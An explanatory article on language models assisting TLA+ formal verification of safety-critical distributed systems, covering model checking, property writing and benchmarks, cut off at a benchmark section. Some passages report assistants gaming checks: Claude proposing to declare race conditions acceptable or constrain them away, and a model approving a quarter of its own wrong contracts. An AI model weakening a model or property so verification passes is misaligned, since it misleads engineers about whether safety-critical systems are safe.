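# Language models as assistants in the formal verification of safety-critical distributed software, and the limits of their reliability

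## What checking a model of a distributed system establishes

Formal verification uses mathematics to check whether a system has the properties its designers want. An engineer writes a precise description of the system and of what it must or must not do. A program then searches for a way the described system could violate these requirements, or checks a proof that it cannot. In distributed software, programs on several computers cooperate by sending messages. The usual language for describing such software formally is TLA+, created by the computer scientist Leslie Lamport. A TLA+ description consists of a system's variables, the states they may start in and the steps that may change them.

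For most of TLA+'s history, people wrote it by hand, and few engineers learned how. Language models, the AI systems behind assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT, can now do much of the writing. The tool described in *Specula* (2026), which uses Claude by default, has checked 48 open-source systems, including the databases MongoDB and ScyllaDB. In the tasks in *TLAPS-Bench* (2026), language models write whole proofs about such systems. The value of these results depends on how much checking a model of a system can establish, whether a person or a language model wrote it.

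### Why tests miss these failures

A program on one computer mostly does the same thing each time it gets the same input, but a program running on several networked computers often does not, because messages can arrive out of order and one machine can stop while the rest carry on. Engineers call the second problem partial failure. The other machines cannot tell at first whether a machine has stopped or is only slow.

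The TaxDC study examined 104 bugs of this kind in four widely used data-centre systems. According to the blog post *[Paper review] TaxDC* (2016), most of them come from a message that arrives at the wrong moment. Alquraan (2018) studied 136 failures that followed a network partition, a fault that cuts some machines off from others, in 25 systems. Most of the failures had catastrophic effects, such as lost data or broken locks, and most needed little or no user input once the partition had occurred.

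Timing alone can make a distributed system fail. The *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) from Amazon Web Services (AWS) traces a long outage to the software that updates the network addresses of AWS's DynamoDB database. For resilience, three independent copies of one component apply address plans. Each copy checks once, before it starts, that its plan is newer than the one in force. On 19 October 2025 one copy ran unusually slowly. Meanwhile another copy applied a much newer plan and began to delete old ones. The slow copy, whose check was now out of date, then overwrote the new plan with its older plan, which the clean-up deleted as obsolete. This left the database's regional address empty, and operators had to repair it by hand.

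Events in a distributed system can occur in far too many orders for tests to cover them all. In *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods*, Newcombe and colleagues (2015) report a bug in DynamoDB's design that could have lost data. The shortest sequence that exposed it had 35 steps, and it had survived design reviews, code reviews and extensive tests with injected faults. Error handling is a particular weak spot. In a 2014 study by Yuan and colleagues, mistakes in handling non-fatal errors triggered 92% of the catastrophic failures. *Systems Correctness Practices at Amazon Web Services* attributes this weakness to error paths being more complicated and less tested than the normal path, which runs constantly.

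Software is safety-critical when its failure could injure or kill people, as in railway signalling. Gerstinger, Kantz and Scherrer describe a signalling platform from the supplier Thales that must meet SIL 4, the highest safety integrity level in the railway standards. It must also be highly available and usually has to meet strict time limits. Safety conflicts with these other demands, since the easiest way to avoid a wrong action is to stop acting. Operators also can't wait for failures in service to reveal bugs, as they often can with a website.

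### Two controllers and a link

*Formal Verification of Consistency for Systems with Redundant Controllers* (Johansson, Pourvatan and colleagues, 2024) describes an industrial control arrangement common in refineries and hydropower plants. A primary controller runs the process while a backup stands by. The primary sends the backup a message, called a heartbeat, at fixed intervals, and the backup takes over when the heartbeats stop. But the heartbeats also stop when the link between the two controllers fails. If the backup takes over while the primary is still running, both controllers drive the same equipment, possibly with inconsistent outputs.

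Three variables suffice for a first version: `p` for the primary, `b` for the backup and `link` for the connection.

```
---- MODULE ControllerPair ----
VARIABLES p, b, link
vars == <<p, b, link>>

Init == p = "on" /\ b = "off" /\ link = "up"

LinkFails ==
  /\ link = "up"
  /\ link' = "down"
  /\ UNCHANGED <<p, b>>

PrimaryCrashes ==
  /\ p = "on"
  /\ p' = "off"
  /\ UNCHANGED <<b, link>>

BackupTakesOver ==
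  /\ b = "off"
  /\ (link = "down" \/ p = "off")
  /\ b' = "on"
  /\ UNCHANGED <<p, link>>

Next == LinkFails \/ PrimaryCrashes \/ BackupTakesOver
Spec == Init /\ [][Next]_vars

NeverBothOn == ~(p = "on" /\ b = "on")
====
```

The sign `==` names a formula, `/\` means "and", `\/` means "or" and `~` means "not". A variable with a prime, such as `link'`, stands for the variable's value after the step. `BackupTakesOver` therefore means that if the backup is off and receives no heartbeat, because the link is down or the primary is off, then the backup may switch on, and nothing else changes. `Next` allows any of the three steps whenever that step's conditions hold, in any order and without probabilities. Under `Spec`, a run begins in `Init`, and each step either follows `Next` or leaves everything as it was.

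The model is the part that describes behaviour, which here is everything down to `Spec`. `NeverBothOn` is a property, and a model together with its properties is a specification. `NeverBothOn` is also a proposed invariant. An invariant is a statement that must be true in every reachable state.

Three variables with two values each give eight conceivable states. Seven are reachable.

| State (p, b, link) | Fewest steps from the start | What can happen next |
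|---|---|---|
| on, off, up | 0 | link fails; primary crashes |
| on, off, down | 1 | primary crashes; backup takes over |
| off, off, up | 1 | link fails; backup takes over |
| off, off, down | 2 | backup takes over |
| on, on, down | 2 | primary crashes |
| off, on, up | 2 | link fails |
| off, on, down | 3 | nothing |

The eighth state, with both controllers on and the link up, is unreachable because the backup switches on only after a fault and nothing in the model repairs a link or restarts a primary. The state (on, on, down) violates the invariant, and the model reaches it in two steps when the link fails and the backup then switches on. Such a sequence from a starting state to a violation is called a counterexample.

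Anyone could find this failure on paper, but the real algorithm that Johansson and colleagues studied was harder to analyse. It used a network switch as a tie-breaker: before taking over, the backup had to confirm that it could still reach the switch. They modelled the algorithm in another language, Timed Rebeca, and checked it under eight scenarios against a property they call "NoDualPrimary", which held in five. It held when one switch on each of the two networks failed, one after the other, but when the same two switches failed at the same moment, both controllers could become primary. A shortcut let the backup skip its test if both networks stopped delivering messages together, on the reasoning that the primary was more likely to have failed than both networks. The check passed for a revised algorithm in which the primary holds its role on a lease that the switch records.

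### How TLC searches

TLC, the standard model checker for TLA+, visits the reachable states of a finite instance of a model and looks for violations. *Model Checking TLA+ Specifications* (Yu, Manolios and Lamport, 1999) describes how it works. TLC keeps a set of the states it has seen and a queue of states whose successors it has yet to compute. It starts with every state that satisfies `Init`. It then takes the state at the front of the queue, computes every state that `Next` allows from there, and evaluates the invariants in each new one. If an invariant is false, TLC stops and prints the path that led there. Otherwise it adds the new state to the queue, and the run ends when the queue is empty. Because TLC explores states in order of their distance from the initial states, no shorter path leads to a violation. Yu and colleagues guarantee this for runs on a single thread.

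TLC stops checking the controller pair at (on, on, down), before it reaches the end of the table. If an engineer removes `NeverBothOn` from the configuration to see the whole state space, TLC instead reports a deadlock, its term for a state with no successor. This happens at (off, on, down), where both faults have happened, the backup is running and the model has no further steps. That is a normal way for the model to end, and the Toolbox help's *Model Overview Page* advises unticking the deadlock check where a specification should allow termination. According to the TLA+ command reference, the line `CHECK_DEADLOCK FALSE` in the configuration file does the same. The engineer could instead add a self-loop, a step that applies only in (off, on, down) and changes nothing. This takes a little more work but keeps the deadlock check active for every other state, where a stuck system might be a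 real fault.

`NeverBothOn` is a safety property, which states that something bad never happens. "Safety" has a narrower sense here than in "safety-critical", and a safety property may simply rule out duplicate invoices. A liveness property states that something good eventually happens, such as the backup coming on once the primary is off, written in TLA+ as `(p = "off") ~> (b = "on")`. TLC can check this property and would report a violation for the specification above, because `Spec` permits a run in which the primary crashes and nothing changes afterwards. The engineer can exclude such runs by adding a fairness assumption, `WF_vars(BackupTakesOver)`, which requires the takeover step to occur eventually if it stays possible. The property then holds, but the assumption relies on the backup's processor continuing to run, which somebody has to justify by other means. The property also sets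 no deadline for the takeover, whereas Johansson and colleagues cite 500 milliseconds as the longest tolerable takeover in process control.

### The bounds of a run

Most designs have no finite set of states. The number of machines is open, and queues can grow without limit. Whoever runs TLC therefore has to choose an instance. A configuration file gives each constant a value, say four machines, and a state constraint limits whatever can grow, say to three waiting messages per machine. As the Toolbox's *Advanced Options Page* explains, TLC does not explore the successors of a state that breaks the constraint. A violation one step further on stays hidden unless another path leads to it. (TLC's documentation often calls this finite instance "the model", which invites confusion with the TLA+ description itself. Neither has anything to do with a language model.)

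Instances have to be small because the number of states multiplies as machines are added. *Specification and Verification With the TLA+ Trifecta* (Konnov, Kuppe and Merz, 2022) specifies the problem of detecting when a distributed computation has finished. Each machine is active or idle and has zero to three waiting messages, which makes eight combinations, so each one added multiplies the total by roughly eight. There are 4,097 reachable states with four machines and 262,145 with six. *The internet discovers TLA+. Now what?* (Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues, 2026) teaches with a leader election whose state count grows from 38 with three computers to more than a million with nine.

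Checking small instances can still reveal many errors. Yu and colleagues could exhaustively check one specification of the Alpha processor's memory only for two processors making at most one request each, but even that run led them to an error. There is no general rule for how large an instance should be, so engineers choose the size based on their understanding of the algorithm.

Some checks limit the length of a run instead. Apalache, a second checker for TLA+, turns all runs up to a chosen number of steps into constraints for an automatic solver. With a limit of ten steps, it will miss a violation that needs eleven. TLC can also search to a fixed depth, and it has a simulation mode that follows randomly chosen runs without trying to cover all states, according to the TLA+ project's *TLC Options Page*. Even in exhaustive mode, TLC stores a 64-bit fingerprint of each state to save space,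 and it may miss part of the state space if two states share a fingerprint. At the end, it prints an estimate of the probability of this, which is usually tiny.

The assumptions about faults are easier to overlook because no configuration file lists them. TLC tries only the events written into the model. Newcombe and colleagues model network errors and repairs, disk errors, crashes and restarts, failures of whole data centres and the actions of human operators. The model of the controller pair includes two faults, both permanent. A failed link never recovers and heartbeats never arrive late, but a temporary loss of heartbeats was one of the three scenarios that broke the real algorithm. If a corrected design passed in this model, it would have been checked only against permanent faults.

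Simplification of this kind has let a bug through in safety-critical work. In *Applying TLA+ in a Safety-Critical Railway Project*, Resch describes how Thales used TLA+ on its SIL 4 railway platform. The checks exposed several design bugs very early, typically race conditions, in which the outcome depends on which of two events comes first. Two more bugs were found after the design phase. One was a naming mistake, and the other was a special case that the engineers had simplified out of the model to limit its state space.

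### Four separate claims

A TLC run that finishes without an error directly supports only one of the four claims that "verified" can cover, which is that no violation exists within the chosen constants, constraints and faults. The model of the controller pair needs no constants or constraints because it has only eight conceivable states, but its short list of faults is still a bound. A clean run would not show how the pair handles a temporary loss of heartbeats, because the model doesn't include that fault. For a protocol that must work with any number of machines, the choice of constants also leaves nearly every system size unchecked.

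A claim that a property holds for systems of every size requires a proof. The proof usually uses an inductive invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every permitted step preserves, however many machines there are. TLAPS, the TLA+ proof system, can check such a proof.

A proof still covers only the model. Whether the running code behaves as the model does is a separate question, called conformance. Engineers new to TLA+ usually ask how anyone knows that the code implements the verified design, and Newcombe and colleagues answer, "we do not know". The record of Raft suggests that their caution is justified. Raft is a protocol by which several servers agree on one order of commands, and it has a TLA+ specification, a manual proof and a machine-checked proof. In tests for the company Antithesis, Lim, Primi and Padhye (2026) found bugs in every Raft implementation they tried.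 HashiCorp's implementation violated the protocol's assumption that each server handles one event at a time. To save time, it processed incoming heartbeats on a separate thread, which could change the server's record of the current election period while the main thread was using it. Logs from a test run show two servers both winning the election for period 286. This violated the same kind of rule as "never both on", even though the protocol's design had a proof. Trace validation is one way to look for such gaps. It records what the real code does and checks that the model permits each recorded step.

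The remaining claim is that the properties match the need, which has no formal statement to check them against. `NeverBothOn` is true even when both controllers are off and nobody is running the plant. The people at the refinery presumably want something different, that the equipment never receives contradictory commands and that some controller is in charge within half a second. When a property held, Resch found it hard to tell whether it was correct or held only because the model was too simple or the property contained a mistake. Some harms are also hard to express as properties of this type. A brief slowdown can make clients retry, and the retries then keep the service overloaded long after the original cause has gone. Newcombe and colleagues knew of no feasible way to model a real system so that tools could predict this.

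### What an assistant may be asked to write

Each of the four claims rests on texts that somebody has to produce. The general word for them is artefacts, and a language model may be asked for any of these:

- The properties, which someone must first extract from requirements in ordinary language.
- The model, drawn either from a written design or from existing code.
- The checker configuration, with its constants, state constraints, list of properties and deadlock setting.
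- The link to the code. This includes instructions that make the program log its steps, a mapping between names in the code and names in the model, and a trace specification, which confines TLC to the logged path. In *SysMoBench* (2025), a benchmark for this kind of work, language models extract the model's components and map the names, and a script builds the trace specification.
- The proof, with its inductive invariant.

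A mistake in any of them can produce a false alarm, which at least attracts attention. It can also produce a vacuous pass, a check that succeeds because it tests nothing, as when an invariant is true of every conceivable state or a model can never take a step. One defence is the mutation test, in which someone deliberately breaks the model or the property and sees whether TLC reports a violation.

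Before language models, engineers wrote all of this themselves. *A Systematic Literature Review on a Decade of Industrial TLA+ Practice* (Bögli, Tsigkanos and Kehrer, 2024) covers 16 industrial reports from 2013 to 2023. Ten concerned cloud systems, two concerned railways and two concerned control systems. Thirteen described use in early design, and only three discussed automatic ways to keep the model and the code consistent. All 16 reported benefits, although the reviewers warn that failures rarely get written up. The main complaints were the steep learning curve and the difficulty of deciding how much detail a model needs. Many engineers at AWS also struggled to become productive in TLA+, and since 2019 the company has developed P, a modelling language closer to ordinary programming.

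## Stating what must never go wrong

TLC reports violations only of properties that somebody has written down, so writing them is the first step. `NeverBothOn` covers only one danger, and a check against it would pass even if the backup never switched on.

### From a hazard to a formula

In safety engineering, a hazard is a system state that can lead to harm. Nancy Leveson's method for deriving requirements from hazards, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), suits distributed software. As *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) explains, it looks for unsafe interactions between components that each work correctly. For each command a controller can give, the analyst asks whether harm could follow if the command is missing, given when it shouldn't be, given at the wrong time, or applied for the wrong length of time. The analyst also inverts each hazard to get a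 safety constraint, a step that *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes.

In the controller pair, the command to examine is the backup's takeover.

| How the takeover goes wrong | What happens to the plant | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| It never comes after the primary stops | Nobody controls it | Whenever both controllers are off, one comes on again |
| It comes while the primary is running | Both controllers drive it | The controllers are never both on |
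| It comes too late | Nobody controls it for too long | A controller comes on within 500 milliseconds |
| It ends too soon | Control lapses again | Once on, the backup stays on until something relieves it |

Each requirement then goes through the same steps:

1. Write it as one sentence that a plant engineer would accept.
2. Turn the sentence into a formula, which an assistant can do.
3. List the faults it must survive and what each component can observe.
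4. Ask for a scenario that should violate the formula, and check that it does.

`NeverBothOn` already covers the second row. The first row needs a liveness property, and an obvious way to write it is wrong. An engineer might tell an assistant that "some controller is eventually on" and get `<>(p = "on" \/ b = "on")`, where `<>` means "eventually". This is a faithful translation. But the primary is on when the run begins, so the formula is true from the first state and nothing that happens later can make it false. Step 4 exposes the mistake, because the scenario that should violate the formula (the primary crashes and nobody takes over) satisfies it. The engineer needs "always eventually", which TLA+ writes as `[]<>`:

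```
SomeoneOn  == p = "on" \/ b = "on"
PlantIsRun == []<>SomeoneOn
FairSpec   == Spec /\ WF_vars(BackupTakesOver)
```

`PlantIsRun` means that at every point in a run, some controller is on or will be later. It holds under `FairSpec`, which adds the fairness assumption already used for the takeover. Putting the fairness on `Next`, as a common template does, would be a mistake here because `Next` includes the faults, so something would eventually have to break. The formula `<>(b = "on")` would then pass, although the backup should never come on in a healthy plant.

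Like the earlier liveness property, `PlantIsRun` sets no deadline. The 500-millisecond requirement needs a model with a clock, which this one lacks.

A second reading can also catch a formula that doesn't match its requirement. The tool in *claimcheck* (2026) has one language model translate the formal text back into plain English without seeing the requirement. A second model then judges whether the translation means the same thing as the requirement. `<>SomeoneOn` would become something like "at some moment at least one controller is on", which a plant engineer could reject without knowing any TLA+. Judges that also saw the formal text scored 1.4 to 4.5 points lower. The benchmark covers four formal languages but not TLA+, and the method's advantage shrinks as the judge gets stronger.

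### The faults a property must survive

The requirements in the first two rows of the table conflict, and how badly depends on the faults. Here are four rules for when the backup may switch on, each checked by hand against the two link and primary faults of the model, with fairness on the takeover:

| The backup may switch on when | `NeverBothOn` | `PlantIsRun` |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Holds | Fails |
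| Heartbeats have stopped | Fails | Holds |
| The link works and the primary is off | Holds | Fails |
| The primary is off, whatever the link is doing | Holds | Holds |

The last rule passes both checks, but nobody could build it. When the link is down, a real backup can't tell whether the primary is off, but the model lets it read the variable `p` directly. An assistant asked to make both properties pass could easily suggest this rule. *AI is a gamechanger for TLA+ users* (Computer Things, 2025) describes similar repairs that Hillel Wayne, a consultant who teaches TLA+, encountered that year. When the checker found a race condition, Claude often proposed declaring race conditions acceptable or adding a constraint under which they never happen. This is why step 3 includes what each component can observe. In this model, the backup may use only whether a heartbeat is present.

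With that restriction, no rule for the backup alone can satisfy both properties. Once the link is down, waiting may leave a dead primary without a replacement, and taking over may put the backup in control alongside a running primary. So the engineer has to change either the rest of the design or the requirement. The design could add a tie-breaker, as the network switch did in the industrial algorithm, or make the primary give up control when it loses contact. The engineer could also weaken the requirement to `[](link = "up") => PlantIsRun`, which requires control only if the link never fails. The third rule satisfies this, provided the backup has some separate way to test the link.

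Choosing the weaker promise is a safety decision, and the requirements should record it as one. Wayne (2026), in *How to find bugs in systems that don't exist*, separates a system's specification from the environment it assumes and the properties it should have. Wayne says that when weaker assumptions break a property, one can't tell in advance whether a more sophisticated system would restore it. Most systems, unlike the controller pair, are too large for an argument by hand.

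Faults also determine which fairness assumption a liveness property needs. Suppose the backup follows the third rule and a failed link can recover. The primary crashes, and then the link drops and recovers forever. Each drop makes the takeover impossible before the backup acts. Weak fairness, `WF`, only requires a step to happen if it stays possible, so it permits this run, in which the plant never regains a controller. Strong fairness, `SF_vars(BackupTakesOver)`, requires the step to happen if it becomes possible again and again, so it excludes this run. A link that fails permanently would still leave the plant without control, so the engineer must also assume that every failed link eventually recovers. An assistant can add both assumptions in two lines, but they may well be false of the equipment. Someone has to find out whether the backup will act during one of the moments when the link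 is up, and whether anyone repairs the link.

### What assistants propose on their own

So far, people have identified the hazard and described in words the property that rules it out. In a 2025 post, Wayne found Claude 3.7 good at translating a precise description of a property into TLA+, which beginners find hard. When asked to think of properties itself, the model suggested almost nothing that wasn't trivial, uninteresting or too close to the implementation. Wayne still concluded that language models were an immense help to people writing specifications.

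By March 2026, about 4% of the TLA+ specifications on GitHub contained the word "Claude". Wayne was much more pessimistic about what beginners were getting. *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications* criticizes one project with specifications in TLA+ and in Alloy, another modelling language. The Alloy file didn't compile, so evidently nobody had run it, and its two assertions merely restated the definition of the rule they were meant to test. In the TLA+ file, a single step sets `gadgetDetected` to true and `decision` to "block", and the matching invariant requires `decision` to be "block" whenever `gadgetDetected` is true. Wayne calls these "obvious properties". They can catch a forgotten guard or variable, but the errors that justify formal methods come from concurrency, or from two events several steps apart.

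Claude did worse with liveness properties. Even with explicit instructions, Wayne and a client couldn't get it to write a good one, or a good property about steps. Wayne didn't know whether the training data had too few examples or liveness itself was harder.

This is the judgement of an experienced consultant who has seen many such files, not a measurement. Wayne also mentions evidence against it. The engineer Cheng Huang got a language model to write a much subtler invariant, that a strict read never returns stale data. But Huang was already an expert, and the system had a complete specification in P. Wayne also warned that the whole article might be obsolete by June. According to YouTube Summaries' *Formal methods, TLA+ and what AI can't specify* (2026), Wayne repeated the criticism in an interview that July, but still based it on the March tests.

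For well-known protocols, assistants can draw on many known properties. Given an implementation of Raft, *Specula* often lists the standard ones, such as that no election period has two leaders. This familiarity causes errors when a system deliberately departs from the textbook, because agents often use the textbook invariant anyway, the Specula team reports. In a post for SIGOPS, the operating-systems group of the Association for Computing Machinery, the team describes asking Claude for a specification of the Raft code in etcd, a widely used data store. Claude produced the specification from the appendix of the Raft paper. In a safety-critical system, a textbook property that doesn't fit the design can raise a false alarm about a deliberate choice. It can also make the list of properties look complete while rules specific to that system go unchecked.

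### An invariant that exposed a bug in etcd

One experiment seems to contradict Wayne. In *An AI wrote its own TLA+ invariant*, Erdem (2026) gave a tool called attest the source of a small program that uses etcd, along with recordings of four runs and an empty list of properties. The program takes out a lease, a claim that expires unless its holder keeps renewing it. It renews the lease, leaves the reply in a buffer, revokes the lease and only then reads the reply. The revocation returns with revision number 3, but the buffered reply has revision number 2 and reports that the lease has three seconds left. Programs use such leases for locks and for choosing a leader, so a program that relied on this reply could go on acting as leader after losing the role.

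Claude Sonnet 4.5, the language model inside attest, wrote a TLA+ model of the lease and an invariant of its own called `ChannelYieldConsistency`. The invariant requires that, once the lease is revoked and the program has read the buffer, the reply's revision is not older than the current one. TLC found a violation after 55 states, with a six-step counterexample, at a cost of about thirty cents. The behaviour matched an open issue filed against etcd in April 2026, after the language model's training data ended.

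The prompts in attest instruct the language model to look for bugs, so Erdem ran a control without the tool. Erdem replaced the revealing event names with neutral labels and asked Claude only what invariants such a system should satisfy and whether the recordings broke any. Claude proposed four invariants, including one that forbids seeing a lease's old state after the lease is revoked, and pointed to the right pair of events.

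`ChannelYieldConsistency` relates events several steps apart, so it isn't one of Wayne's obvious properties. But Erdem knew about the bug beforehand and wrote the program to reproduce it, so every recording already contained the anomaly. The assistant had to recognise an error in recorded behaviour, which is easier than working out what could go wrong in a design that has never run. Erdem also acknowledges that this is one case, that the language model already had information about etcd's interface, that a revision number going backwards is a well-known warning sign, and that a careful person would have seen it in the same recording. On a second program that Erdem believed correct, attest checked 485,401 states against six invariants of its own and found no violation. This is the expected result if the program is correct, but weak invariants would also produce it.

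Wayne suspected in 2025 that some of Claude's failures came from having only a prompt and an occasional script, and the etcd result fits that suspicion. Giving a model recordings, design documents and accounts of past incidents probably improves the properties it proposes more than wording the request better.

### Measured errors in Rust contracts

Nobody seems to have measured how well assistants turn hazards into TLA+ properties, but there are good measurements of a related task, writing contracts for Verus, which checks Rust programs against them. A contract has a precondition, which defines the valid inputs, and a postcondition, which defines the correct outputs for those inputs. In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) gave six language models 581 problems from the programming contest site Codeforces and asked for a contract without a program. Each model had $2.50 and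 75 minutes per problem, could run Verus, and saw three sample tests.

The study's hidden tests came from Codeforces, where contestants attack each other's solutions with awkward inputs. The researchers made the contracts executable and ran them on valid and invalid inputs, and on right and wrong outputs. A contract had to classify every case correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro's contracts did this on 77.8% of the problems, GPT-5.3 Codex's on 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6's on 51.1%. The three open-weight models scored between 21.5% and 25.5%, partly because many of their contracts didn't compile. Newer language models would probably do better.

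Some of the wrong contracts omitted a condition on the inputs, some rejected correct outputs, and some accepted wrong ones. The researchers illustrate the last kind with a search for the leftmost position of a number in a sorted list. A contract that only requires the number to be at the returned position will accept any occurrence, and Verus could then certify a program that returns the wrong one. Overly permissive contracts like this were common. GPT-5.3 Codex scores 76.6% when the tests include only cases that a contract should accept, and almost 19 points lower when they also include cases that the contract should reject.

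GPT-5.3 Codex could solve most of the problems it specified wrongly, so their difficulty doesn't fully explain its errors. Agarwal and colleagues looked at 187 problems with a single correct output for each input where the model's contract, its statement of what makes an answer correct, was wrong. The model wrote a correct Python program for 153 of them.

AI judges missed many of these errors. When GPT-5.3 Codex reviewed its own contracts, it approved 49 (26%) of the 191 that a concrete test had shown to be wrong. A judge from another developer might do better. But for a property that protects people, even a much smaller miss rate would be too high to let the judge make the final decision.

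A later study, *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), generated 13,716 files and ran three further checks on the contracts that Verus had accepted together with a program. The checks tested whether the contract was trivial, whether it classified test cases correctly, and whether Verus could prove it equivalent to a reference contract. Only 42.3% got through all three without a flag. One accepted contract, for a function that returns the shortest list from a collection, required the result to have the minimum length but did not require it to come from the collection. Given the lists [1, 2] and [3], it would allow [9].

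The other 57.7% aren't all wrong. A failed proof of equivalence may mean only that Verus couldn't find the proof, or that the reference was defective. Wang and colleagues picked out 61 suspicious references and judged 36 probably defective. When they repaired one of these, 10 of the 11 generated contracts that had failed against it turned out to be equivalent to the new version.

Contest problems are easier to formalize than hazards in one respect, because the problem statement is complete and involves no faults, delays or competing goals. An engineer who asks for a property of a railway junction gives the assistant much less information.

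### Whether intent can come from the code

A checker compares a property with a model, or a contract with a program. If both leave out the same thing, the check passes. Lahiri (2026) concludes in *Intent Formalization* that only the user can say whether a specification is correct. Expert review of the formula does not settle the question either. In one of Lahiri's examples, reviewers gave a "strong" rating to a contract for finding the common elements of two lists. The contract required only that every element of the result appear in both inputs, without duplicates, so an empty result would always satisfy it.

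The argument is sound, but an assistant working on existing software rarely starts with nothing. Comments, tests, bug reports and the revision history all contain evidence of what the developers want. Specula makes its agents cite such evidence for each invariant, and in MongoDB this corrected a textbook assumption. Raft treats an entry as committed only once a majority of servers have it in durable storage, but MongoDB can be configured to count copies in memory, which is faster. Specula found this change in the revision history and wrote a weaker invariant to match. A person new to the code might easily have got this wrong.

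Failed checks can also reveal some of what a specification is missing. In *KVerus* (2026), a language model repeatedly failed to prove part of CortenMM, a memory manager written in Rust. The specification lacked two conditions, which a human expert then added. One was needed to stop a step from looking for the parent of a tree's root. Failed checks help when an error makes a true-looking claim unprovable, but there is no failure to investigate when an omission makes the claim easier to prove.

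So a repository can show much of what its developers intended, but the part it lacks matters most for safety. An invariant inferred from the code may repeat the code's mistake. Issue histories record only failures that have already happened, and a new signalling system has no such history, so its safety requirements must be stated before a failure injures anyone. MongoDB's history shows that its developers accepted weaker durability for speed, but it can't show whether a hospital that stores drug orders in the database would do the same.

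An assistant can still help get the missing part from the people who know it. TiCoder, a system that Lahiri describes, looks for inputs on which several plausible programs disagree and asks the user to answer yes, no or undefined for each proposed result. In a small study with 15 professional developers, it raised the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly from 40% to 84%. The tasks were ordinary programming exercises, but the same kind of question suits the controller pair. An assistant could ask whether the backup should switch on when the link is down and the primary may still be running. The answer may be yes if the plant's worst danger is a cooling pump that stops, but it is probably no if contradictory commands could burst a pipe.

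## Drafting a specification from a written description

Once the properties exist, somebody has to describe the behaviour they constrain. During design there is no code to derive it from, only requirements, diagrams and perhaps a few pages of prose. An assistant can quickly turn these into a TLA+ model, but it has to decide many details the prose leaves open.

A design document for the controller pair might contain the sentence "If the heartbeats stop, the backup takes over." This doesn't specify whether a failed link can recover, whether a crashed primary can restart, or whether the backup checks for heartbeats and switches on in a single step. `BackupTakesOver` combines the check and the switch in one step, but a real backup might detect the missing heartbeats, take a moment to start up, and switch on after they have returned. The DynamoDB outage began with a similar gap between a check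 and the action that relied on it. If an assistant merges the two steps, the model leaves out this failure and no tool will report it. It helps to ask the assistant for a list of such decisions along with the draft, because a plant engineer can review the list without knowing TLA+.

### The repair loop

The assistant writes a model and a configuration file. SANY, the TLA+ parser, checks the syntax, and TLC then runs the model. If either tool reports an error, the assistant reads the message, edits the files and tries again. Assistants can run both tools themselves. Markus Kuppe, who works on the TLA+ tools, announced a server for this in May 2025 in *Brainstorming for the GenAI-accelerated TLA+ challenge*, a mailing-list thread.

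The messages differ in how much they help.

| Result | What the assistant learns | What it still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| SANY rejects the file | Where the parser got stuck | What is wrong there |
| A constant has no value | The constant's name | Whether the model needs that constant |
| A step leaves a variable unassigned | The variable's name | Whether the variable should change |
| TLC finds a violation or deadlock | A path to the bad state | Whether the model, the property or the design is at fault |
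| TLC runs out of time | Only that the search was too large | Which details it can safely drop |
| No error | How many states TLC visited | Whether the check tested anything |

Syntax errors are well suited to repeated checking with a parser. Wayne's 2025 post in Computer Things gives a definition with two typical beginner's mistakes, `=` where TLA+ needs `==` and `!=` where it needs `#`. The error message from the parser, SANY, gives only the position of the first mistake and explains neither. Claude 3.7 fixed both by running the parser repeatedly. It also corrected configuration files that it had first written in the wrong syntax, and it accurately explained counterexamples of more than 20 steps. It was less dependable at running the model checker, TLC, and often used invalid terminal commands instead of the editor's command until Wayne added a warning to every prompt.

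A counterexample leaves more room for a bad repair. In the controller pair, an assistant could remove the violation of `NeverBothOn` by deleting `LinkFails` from `Next`. With the deadlock check off, TLC would then find three reachable states instead of seven, and both `NeverBothOn` and `PlantIsRun` would pass. The counterexample shows how the bad state arises, but not which of its steps the designers can prevent. The engineer should therefore settle the properties and the list of faults before the loop starts, and let the assistant edit only the protocol. A sudden drop in the number of states is also a reason to check what the last repair removed.

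### Thirty language models without the loop

In *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026), Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues at Loyola University Chicago measured how well language models write specifications when they get no error messages. They collected 205 public specifications and set aside 26 usable ones as test items. For each test item, they gave the models the specification's comments as its description. They tested 25 open-weight models with four prompting strategies, for 650 runs per strategy.

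| Strategy | What the language model received | Parsed | Passed TLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot | The comments and three worked examples | 26.6% | 0% |
| Progressive | The same, with guidance on each part of a specification | 24.9% | 8.6% |
| Fill-in-the-middle | The first and last 30% of the real specification | 14.2% | 0% |
| Half completion | The first half, the comments and the configuration | 12.2% | 0% |

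The three zeros are mostly an artefact of the test, because at least 97% of the TLC failures under those strategies came from the set-up. For example, TLC couldn't find a module that the file imported. The results therefore can't show that progressive prompting is what makes a specification correct, although Bisharat and colleagues draw that conclusion. Their companion test, which gave five proprietary language models the few-shot prompt, also contradicts it. GPT-5's specifications parsed on all 26 items and passed TLC on seven.

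The 8.6% is also an average over very unequal models, some with only one or two billion parameters. The best of them, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1, passed TLC on 14 of the 26 items. It clearly beat the 70-billion-parameter version at writing whole specifications. The paper reports that the smaller version did better under every strategy, but in half completion the larger version's output parsed three times and the smaller version's once.

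The team sorted the recurring errors, which it calls hallucinations, into five classes:

- Mathematical symbols in place of TLA+'s plain-text operators, such as ∧ for `/\`.
- Syntax from other languages. Under progressive prompting, 12.6% of the files contained semicolons, which the parser rejects.
- Leaked reasoning or formatting. The language model QwQ left its private reasoning in every completion it wrote.
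- Wrong length. Half completions averaged about three and a half times the length of the missing text.
- Broken structure, such as a missing line of equals signs at the end of the module. More than 243 of the progressive files lacked it.

A short script could repair many of these. The first class may depend on the parser's version, since *August 2025 Monthly Development Update* (Helwer, 2025) lists only symbols such as ℕ as not yet supported by the main TLA+ parsers. More importantly, all five classes concern the form of the text, so a specification that leaves out a fault or assumes too much fairness may contain none of them.

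### TLA+-Bench

The following month, the same group built a stricter test in *TLA+-Bench* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026). They gathered 1,300 specifications from 13 public repositories, 403 of them with a configuration that TLC can run. Of these 403, 146 model a system. They removed 46 that have only one reachable state, because any language model would pass them, and used the remaining 100 for the evaluation.

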